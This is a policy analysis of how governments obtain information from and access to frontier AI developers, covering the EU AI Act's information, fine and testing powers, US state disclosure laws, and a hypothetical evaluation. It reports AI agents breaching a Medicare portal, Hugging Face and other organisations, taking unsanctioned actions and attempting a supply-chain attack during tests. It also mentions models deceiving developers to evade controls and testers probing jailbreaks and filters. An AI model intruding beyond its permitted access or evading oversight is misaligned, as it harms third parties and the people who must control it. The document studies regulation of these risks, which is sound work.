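Governments need more than the model itself. The Commons committee warns that a company cooperating by choice can still withhold a new model until launch, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when officials disagree with it about whether a model is safe. Two events in 2026 illustrate the disclosure problem and point to different remedies.

In the first case, Anthropic gave internal data to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's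 August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is a considerable success for voluntary access, because an outsider saw confidential evidence and publicly contradicted the company that supplied it.

However, readers cannot check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and a regulator might well have kept the evidence secret too. But a regulator would have made that decision itself, and it could have acted on the evidence without publishing it. METR is a private body with no authority over Anthropic, and its access gave no government any right to see the redacted evidence.

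In the second event, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, so for about three months the officials responsible for the portal could neither investigate the breach nor warn anyone about it. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

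Australia lacked a requirement for developers to report incidents by a deadline. A power to test models would not have helped, and a power to demand documents would have helped only if somebody had known what to ask for. Because a reporting duty could apply only once the developer discovered the breach, it would have to include some obligation to monitor for breaches. The United States has moved towards mandatory reporting. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

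Incidents have also occurred during government testing. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade outlet eWeek.

Some were directed at real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. It made the episode public within weeks, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). Developers who lend out models with weakened safeguards have good reason to ask how the borrower will contain them, and they would have the same concern if the law required them to lend the models.

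### The European Commission before and after August 2026

The European Commission sought access first without enforcement powers and then with them, so the two periods can be roughly compared. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Commission said on 11 May 2026 that it was still in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about access to their latest models.

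| Period | What the Commission sought | What is publicly known of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | Access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models, by negotiation | Anthropic agreed to give access to Mythos in June; what the Commission learned from it is not public |
| From 2 August 2026 | Answers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, by formal request | The requests are public, but the answers are not |

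The comparison is therefore about timing and provides little evidence about the quality of what the Commission received. Even the timing poses a problem for both sides of the debate. AISI, which had no prospect of compulsory powers, published its findings on Mythos in April. The Commission, which was months away from having such powers, was still negotiating in May. If the threat of enforcement persuaded developers to grant access, one would expect the Commission to have received it first.

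There are other explanations. AISI had worked with Anthropic for well over a year and had a large technical team ready, and Britain may have seemed a safer place to send a model that could break into critical infrastructure. Anthropic may also have been wary of the Commission because of its coming power to impose fines. One case, with one model and two public bodies, is too little evidence to show which of these mattered most.

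### Partner or enforcer

That last possibility underlies the main argument for keeping access voluntary, that developers share more with a partner than with an enforcer. An engineer who suspects a weakness in a filter can show it to AISI today and get expert help. If the same officials could fine the company, its lawyers would want to review the disclosure first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes a related argument against turning AISI into a regulator, that doing so would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted and independent technical body.

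In some cases, voluntary access has given governments more than a cautious legal department would volunteer to an opponent. According to Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) deep, non-public access to test the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including variants built to be helpful without the usual refusals. AISI also says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches and let it support their decisions about safety. These examples don't establish how much of this access a sound evaluation requires.

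Still, nobody has observed the same developer dealing with the same testers under both arrangements, so the size of the effect is unknown. Companies' candour with a partner also has limits, and AISI has no way to measure what they have left out.

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposing British proposal on 13 July 2026. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm, according to MLex.

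The two positions partly overlap. The Tony Blair Institute also wants legislation on frontier AI safety, through a narrow bill that would delegate technical details such as model access. AISI could continue testing by agreement while a separate regulator held the power to compel access. The Commons committee appears to want a similar arrangement. It asks the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation on which AISI has relied, but its ten critical gaps in Britain's framework include the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

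If AISI and the regulator are separate bodies, it is hard to decide what information they should share. If AISI has to hand over its findings, developers will soon see its testers as working for the regulator and may be less candid with them. If AISI is not allowed to share its findings, the regulator will have to recruit its own testers from the same small pool of people, or act without knowing what another part of the government already knows. As a compromise, AISI could keep ordinary findings confidential but be required to report any serious danger that the developer declined to address. Developers would then know in advance which conversations could lead to an order, although they might also become more guarded about the most serious dangers.

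British ministers have not decided between voluntary and compulsory access. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier government plan to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary role. This would have made the institute harder to abolish but given it no right of access to models. On 23 September 2026, the day before Politico reported the White House's request, the AI minister Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

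Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should instead respond to the events of September by depending less on early access. It could help British testing firms become trusted providers, and it could research ways to verify claims about AI and trace what agents do. AISI has the skills for this, and other national institutes already use its testing software. The plan would make AISI useful in other ways, but it would not replace the early warning AISI gave about Mythos.

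The candour argument is strongest for information that an official would not know to ask for, such as an engineer's tentative concern or a slightly odd test result. It is much weaker for a finished model, details of a known intrusion or redacted evidence, because a regulator can specify each of these in a written demand and a reluctant developer is unlikely to hand them over out of goodwill.

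## Powers to demand documents and information

In the European Union, that written demand is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, the mildest of the Act's compulsory powers.

### Who may ask, and for what

The European Commission sends the request, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed by the Commission, can also ask the Commission to request information. The panel must substantiate its request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own work, which includes warning the AI Office about systemic risks. A developer may therefore have to answer questions even when nobody suspects it of breaking the law.

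The Commission can ask for the documentation a developer has drawn up to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55, such as a technical description of the model and the results of its evaluations. It can also ask for any further information it needs to assess compliance. If an agent broke out of a test environment, officials might ask for the risk assessment written before the test, which ought to exist already, and for a list of the outside systems the agent reached, which the developer would have to compile. The main limit is that the information must be necessary for assessing compliance, so officials who wanted every message the safety team had sent would have to connect those messages to a duty in the Act.

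Article 91 lets each request set its own deadline, so officials can allow a few days for a file that already exists and longer for an answer that takes work. This is sensible, but it guarantees the developer no minimum time to reply. The request must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the European Commission's published text says the developer remains "fully responsible" for what they send.

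### The fine for silence or falsehood

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

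News reports often mention only the 3%, which misstates the position of smaller companies. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Below that point the fixed sum applies, and above it the percentage does:

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
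| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The rule is therefore proportionally harsher on a small developer than on a large one. An actual fine may be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the company has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

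The same maximum fine applies to withholding information and to breaking the Act's substantive rules. A company whose records are merely embarrassing therefore risks a larger fine by withholding them than by handing them over. A company whose records would prove a grave breach has less incentive to comply, since it faces the same maximum either way. Its choice would depend largely on whether the Commission would fine it for both the refusal and the breach, and on what else the Commission might do. The Act also does little to penalise delay. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which would normally grow for as long as a company refused to comply, but only in the sentence on how to set amounts. The only penalties the article empowers the Commission to impose are fines.

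### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients, and its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

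Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. It must reply only if the Commission makes a formal decision requiring it to. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Article 91 obliges the developer to answer, so a lawyer who relied on the title could have wrongly advised a developer that it could ignore the letter without risking a fine.

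Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and says the letters were more complex than their title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may be as useful as the requests, since officials can learn from an employee's tip which document to ask for.

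The AI Office needs people to read the replies. According to Pisonero Hernández, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, little more than one for each company that received a request. A staff that small can compare answers to a common set of questions but would struggle to follow up thirty sets of answers at once.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

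The Office already had a more urgent matter to deal with, the intrusions by the two companies' agents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

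OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The EU's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October, Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had questioned the two companies and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

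According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which draws on the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU had been affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

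This sequence is some of the best evidence so far for a power to demand documents, because the same officials saw what two companies volunteered and found that it fell short. But only those officials have seen the documents, and an agency with a new power has some reason to judge voluntary cooperation inadequate. It is also not known whether the compulsory answers were any better. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies on 6 December. The process has also been slow, since Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, more than four months after the companies disclosed the incidents.

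### Whether the Act reaches unreleased models

Any investigation will face a dispute about the Act's scope. Both incidents happened during testing, and according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the Act does not cover such a model, the Commission may have no breach to punish.

The narrow reading starts from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", in the text reproduced by Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the same providers. A prototype under evaluation is still in development and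 has not reached the market. On this reading it is not a general-purpose AI model, so its developer owes no duties for it, and the Commission cannot demand documents about it or fine anyone for what the prototype did. The lawyers who take this view have the more natural reading of the words. They can also argue that it is more practical, because a company knows when it has put a model on the market, whereas it is much harder to identify when an experiment becomes risky enough to regulate.

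*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) defends a broader reading, under which the Act may cover models that are never released publicly. The exclusion covers models used for research, development or prototyping. An unreleased model that a company puts to work, for instance to write code for products it sells, has arguably moved beyond prototyping. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, gives this argument some support. It exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Those conditions would hardly be needed if internal use always fell outside the law. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so a court could decide that this one cannot override the definition.

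Andrš considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves, because this would often happen inside the company. That is a strong reason to want the broad reading, but not evidence that legislators adopted it. They could settle the matter by amending the definition.

The broad reading also fits a model that spends months writing production code better than one that engineers are putting through a hacking test, as they were in July. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the July incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, in which case it would not matter that the models were being tested.

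The dispute matters less for information requests than for fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models subject to the duties for systemic risk. How they contain agents and secure their test environments affects whether they meet those duties, so the Commission can argue that it needs the information even if the prototype is exempt. Both companies have replied, whatever their view of the law. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline, though it may have done so as a precaution, without accepting that the Act applied.

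### What American states make companies disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 rely mainly on disclosure without a request. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three while the Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering the risk thresholds they use, the security of their model weights and their decisions about internal use. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The laws differ more in what developers must tell the state:

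| | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Continuing filings with a state agency | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None of this kind | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Ownership and business information | $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Ownership and business information | $3 million for later violations |

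Illinois adds independent audits for large developers. But none of the state laws compared here has an equivalent to Article 91, which lets officials require a company to fill a gap they find in its published framework. A state attorney general may be able to do this with general investigative powers, which have their own legal limits. European penalties can also be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum of €300 million in Europe for withholding a document, while a $1 million penalty for a single violation in California would have little effect on a company that size. The state laws may, however, allow several penalties for a violation that continues.

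Automatic reporting suits cases like the Medicare breach in Australia, in which officials did not know there was anything to ask about. What gets reported depends on how an incident is defined. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, in cases where a draft federal bill would not. The state definitions also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported if it injured nobody and the model had not deceived its developer.

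In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The approach is meant to help legislators who may entrench bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait, which makes a law that produces evidence a reasonable place to begin. SB 53's provisions for trusting companies are much better developed than its provisions for checking their claims. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the industry well, and some have since joined it, including an author now at Anthropic and an adviser now at OpenAI.

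The federal bill in the comparison, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would give officials a less direct power. Large developers would have to show unredacted material to licensed private auditors, and the director of CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model. Officials could therefore have a question investigated without demanding the documents, but they would depend on the auditor's account of them. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could suspend much of each of the three state laws.

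### What the documents leave out

A developer can answer every question truthfully and still leave officials with a poor picture of its model, because the developer decided what to measure and when to stop. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these decisions are often value judgements that look technical. In Europe, many developers show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which identifies the stages at which they must disclose information but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

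One of Martino Lena's examples comes from the report that OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI assumed it could have and counted refusals as successes.

Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 57% if testers drop them, and 40% if they count as failures. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. But another developer could choose differently and report a lower score for an equally dangerous model, and an official comparing the two headline scores would wrongly conclude that this model was less dangerous.

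The same report acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. A regulator could not determine whether that was acceptable by getting better documents, because the disagreement is about how much risk to take.

Decisions about when to stop testing are even easier to overlook. A developer may accurately report that testers spent 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although they might have found one in 400 hours. Failure to find a weakness is informative only if officials also know how hard the developer looked and why it stopped.

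Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would record what they decided at each point and the principle behind it. The Office could then see which developers were consistent outliers and ask them why, but it would not tell them what to decide. Published documents already reveal many of these choices, so the Office could draft a first version of the taxonomy without waiting for the companies.

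The Office can already ask some of these questions, because the reason a developer stopped testing is often relevant to whether it has complied. A shared taxonomy would make the answers comparable and save officials from guessing which choices a company had made. Martino Lena would introduce it through the next revision of the code of practice. This is a weakness because developers do not have to sign the code. Companies might also fill in the new categories with standard phrases, as they often do when they control the wording of a disclosure.

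Even if a developer kept a complete and candid record of its choices, regulators would still have to take its word for the results. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Officials might check claims about computing power against data-centre records, but they would need access to the model to check evaluation results.

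## The European Union's power to test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a general-purpose model itself or have outside experts do it, and the developer must give them access to the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, changes nothing between Article 77 and Article 95, so Article 92 keeps its original wording. An implementing regulation that the Commission adopted the same month specifies what access can include.

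### Grounds for an evaluation

The two grounds in Article 92 cover different models. Officials can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, including a small company's, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", a word the Act doesn't define. A reply might be insufficient because it leaves questions blank, or because it reports test results that officials can't check. If the second kind of reply counts, almost any claim about safety could justify a test. Developers will prefer the narrower meaning, and no court has yet ruled on which one applies.

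The EU can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting documents, but only if it is a model with systemic risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, so a fault that harmed a single customer would not qualify.

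This kind of evaluation may follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Article 92 allows evaluations "in particular" after an alert, so the Office can also act without one. The panel can use an alert to put pressure on the Office, but an alert does not oblige the Office to test the model.

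Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Board can advise against a test but cannot veto it. Article 92 sets no deadline for its advice, so in an emergency the speed of an evaluation would depend partly on how quickly 27 governments responded.

The Office can then choose to hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This could produce a better test, because officials who know how a model's filters work can choose attacks that strain them. The developer also learns from the dialogue that a test may be coming.

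### What access can include

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the program people write to train or run a model, and it reveals little about what the model has learned, which is stored in the weights. Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation is therefore important, because it lists weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

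The list also includes the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. The regulation doesn't explain the phrase, but this ability would plausibly let a tester pause an agent halfway through a task, read its memory, delete an instruction to be careful and watch what the agent does next. An ordinary customer cannot do this with a commercial product.

A developer could formally comply with such a request and still make the test useless. For example, if an evaluation needs 60,000 queries, testing would take 60 days on an account limited to 1,000 queries a day, but only three days at 20,000 a day. The Commission can prevent this by specifying minimum performance, response times and throughput in its decision. The developer must also remove technical "or other" constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The words "or other" would presumably cover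 a contract term forbidding testers to attack the model's safeguards.

The Commission can have logging disabled, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports the rule because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. However, disabling logging weakens security, since companies also use logs to detect intruders.

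The Commission made modest changes to these provisions after publishing a draft in March 2026. The draft, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), would have let the Commission require developers "to disable and remove any logging measures" that could track its access. Only "disable" remains in the final text, which suggests that a developer may have to switch off its monitoring for the testers but need not dismantle it.

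The final text allows slightly deeper access than the draft. The draft listed "all levels of access granted to employees" among the kinds of access, and the final version adds that access "is not limited to" those levels. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had objected that the employee standard was inconsistent because it depended on the provider. It wanted to limit the Commission to access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final regulation sets a looser test, requiring access to be "appropriate" to those objectives. However, it also limits the developer's duty to the elements of the model necessary for the purposes of Article 92, so a company could still argue that a request went too far.

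Uuk asked the Commission to state that it could test both the version of a model on sale and versions without safety measures, which CAISI often tests by agreement. The final text does not mention versions without safety measures. If a developer's own staff use one, the Commission could probably require it as a form of employee-level access, but the developer might reply that it is a research model outside the Act. The same dispute about scope affects requests for documents and makes it doubtful whether the Office could compel a test before a model's release.

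A developer ordered to hand over weights might also argue that the regulation exceeds the Act. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a power but cannot expand it, and "technical means and tools" could refer to ways of reaching a model rather than to the model itself. The Commission has the stronger argument, because Article 92 lets it request access to "the general-purpose AI model", and the weights are the core of the model. But weights are so valuable that a developer might still sue.

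### An invented evaluation from alert to result

Suppose a company called Tarn sells a model with systemic risk across the EU. According to Tarn's safety report, its filters block 98% of attempts to get help attacking the control software of power stations.

On 1 March the scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert because outside researchers have obtained working attack code from the model. Tarn has nothing to do yet and may not know about the alert. Article 92 gives it no chance to contest the panel's suspicion before the Office acts. In mid-March the Office consults the Board, and Tarn has no formal role there either.

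In April the Office invites Tarn to a structured dialogue. Tarn explains how it arrived at 98% and offers to repeat the test with officials watching. Tarn could decline the dialogue without being fined under the Act, but that would probably bring the demand for access sooner. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Under the implementing regulation, the invitation restarts that period whether or not Tarn accepts, up to an overall limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

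On 3 May the Commission adopts its access decision. The decision must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the time limit, and the fines for refusal. The Commission asks Tarn for the model with and without its filters, 20,000 queries a day, and the ability to change the system state. It also asks Tarn not to log the testers' accounts. Tarn has until 24 May to comply.

Tarn must now provide the access or risk a fine, with the same maximum as for withholding documents. It can object in several ways:

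- It may ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline. The Commission will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.
- It may submit reasoned observations if it thinks an outside expert lacks independence or otherwise fails the Act's criteria.
- It may ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, for example because testers don't need the unfiltered model for the stated purpose. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision unless a judge orders it.

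The implementing regulation has no separate procedure for disputing the terms of access before complying. According to PPC Land, AI & Partners raised this gap in the draft as a problem under the EU Charter's right to an effective remedy. Tarn can go to court, but a judgment that the Commission asked for too much would not undo the disclosure if testers had seen the model's internals by then.

Testing starts on 24 May. On the third day, Tarn's abuse-detection system wrongly flags the testers as criminals and suspends their accounts. Tarn has to restore them because the suspension materially impedes the evaluation. Even if Tarn believes the testers are being reckless, the regulation gives it no right to stop them. Because logging is off, it also cannot see exactly what they are doing.

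By the end of June the testers have made 5,000 attempts, and the filters have let through 400 of them, or 8%. That is four times the 2% that Tarn reported. The difference doesn't show that Tarn lied, because the testers may have used cleverer attacks or spent longer on each one. Officials would have to compare the two methods before drawing a conclusion.

The Commission can now drop the matter, ask Tarn to strengthen its filters or begin proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it proposes a fine, it must send Tarn its preliminary findings, and Tarn may reply in writing. But neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to send Tarn the results when testing ends. This is a practical weakness as well as a procedural one, because Tarn cannot fix a fault it does not know about. When CAISI found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement, OpenAI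 fixed them within one business day. European officials are free to share a finding just as quickly, and would have strong reason to if the flaw were dangerous, but the law does not require them to.

The public has no right to the results. Uuk recommended that the Commission publish a redacted summary after each evaluation, so that journalists and the European Parliament could judge the Commission's work. He also wanted the length of an evaluation to depend on how complex and risky the model is. The final regulation contains neither requirement.

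In this example, four months pass between the alert and the results. The Office could have saved several weeks by skipping the dialogue and setting a shorter deadline. But a process that requires a consultation and a formal decision is unlikely to be as fast as AISI, which reported on Anthropic's Mythos less than a week after the company chose to share it.

### Data, code and buildings

The Act gives officials a different set of powers over AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU law, supervise most systems. The amendments of July 2026 put the AI Office in charge of many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI, for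 instance, builds both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the Office generally supervises both.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems supervised by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not listed among the forms of access | Full access to data sets for high-risk systems, where necessary |
| Source code | Available through a reasoned request for access | For high-risk systems, only if necessary and if other checks have failed |
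| Weights | Listed in the implementing regulation | Not specifically mentioned |
| Entry to premises | No express power | Business premises in the EU |
| Oral questions to staff | No express power in an evaluation | Allowed during an inspection |

Article 74 provides for access to data sets. Data can matter to an evaluation because a model that has seen the test questions during training may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The European Commission might try to obtain a model's training data through a request for information or as part of its access under Article 92, but neither provision names data sets as plainly as Article 74 does.

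Article 74 sets stricter conditions for access to source code. An authority may see the code of a high-risk system, one used in a sensitive area such as employment, only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted testing and audits based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 92 has no equivalent rule, so the Office can ask for the code without first trying anything else when it is investigating systemic risk. Article 74's powers over high-risk systems will matter little until at least December 2027, because the July amendments postponed the main requirements for such systems until then.

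Officials have much more power to enter and search premises when they supervise AI systems than when they supervise models. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets authorities make unannounced site visits and enter business premises to look for evidence. The new Article 75a gives the AI Office these powers for the systems it supervises. Its officials may examine and copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents on the spot. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office must tell the national authority before a visit, but Article 75a doesn't require it to warn the company.

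The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Office to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to submit to an inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. The Act sets out no comparable procedure for a developer that refuses access to a model. However, Article 75a lets a company leave a "simple request" for information about a system unanswered, while Article 91 does not allow this for requests about models.

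Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines, copy records, seal rooms and demand explanations of how algorithms work. Article 92 of the AI Act contains no similar inspection power, so the Commission has no express power to enter a developer's premises when it supervises a general-purpose model.

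The Commission might get its testers onto a developer's premises if the developer cooperates. If employees can reach the weights only from a secure room, the Commission could require the developer to give the testers the same access, which would mean letting them into the room. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it, but Article 92 of the AI Act would not let officials enter anyway or call the police. A court would probably be reluctant to find an implied power of entry, because in July 2026 legislators added detailed rules on entering premises for AI systems to the same Act, with a role for national judges, and left the provisions on models unchanged.

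This produces an odd result when one company makes both the model and the system. The AI Office could enter OpenAI's European offices to investigate ChatGPT but not, under Article 92, to investigate the model that runs it. The distinction may be less sharp in practice, because information collected in an inspection of a system may be used for the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the duties on models. Officials could arguably use evidence about the model that they found while properly inspecting the system. They would have a harder time if the inspection were a pretext, because the Office must state the subject and purpose of each inspection.

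For frontier models, the Commission probably gains more from its ability to demand weights and employee-level access than it loses by being unable to search an office. Article 75a covers only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. A right to enter a sales office in Dublin would not bring officials much closer to the engineers or the weights. Officials can use an order for remote access to examine a model wherever the developer keeps it, as long as the developer wants to keep selling in Europe.

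### No publicly known evaluation

As of early December 2026, the AI Office is not publicly known to have ordered an evaluation under Article 92. The publicly known formal steps are requests for information. The lack of public reports is only moderately good evidence that no evaluation has begun, because the Commission has no duty to announce one and a developer might prefer not to disclose it.

The Office had indicated that it would start gently. In its published guidance, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) says that the Office may turn to its formal powers if those dialogues do not resolve its concerns, but that it is difficult to predict how it will use them. The newest and most capable models have no grace period, but developers of models that were on the market before 2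 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so there is little point in evaluating their compliance earlier.

The AI Office has gone four months without a known evaluation, which is not unusual by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares this with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, when the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The team enforcing that law had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office has a small unit for models with systemic risk, and Christoph says independent evaluators able to test frontier models are scarcer still. The Office could therefore find a developer's answers insufficient, as it reportedly did with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered, and still hesitate to order a test it would struggle to carry out well.

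## How much access a sound evaluation needs, and its security risks

The European Commission may demand any level of access to a model, from what a customer has to its weights, but the law does not specify how much a particular test requires. Officials may clear a dangerous model if they ask for too little access, but any access beyond what the test needs unnecessarily exposes the developer's most valuable secrets to more people.

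### What each level of access reveals

Suppose officials want to know whether a model would help a criminal attack the control systems of a waterworks. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs, but they can pose as the criminal and ask for help in as many ways as they can think of. If the model writes working attack code, they know it would help. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, refused, or was blocked by a separate filter. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers with only this access cannot study the filters separately from the model.

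Testing a version without safeguards, as CAISI often does, removes part of this doubt, but it doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to bypass. To learn that, testers need the version on sale, and preferably the ability to turn each filter on and off.

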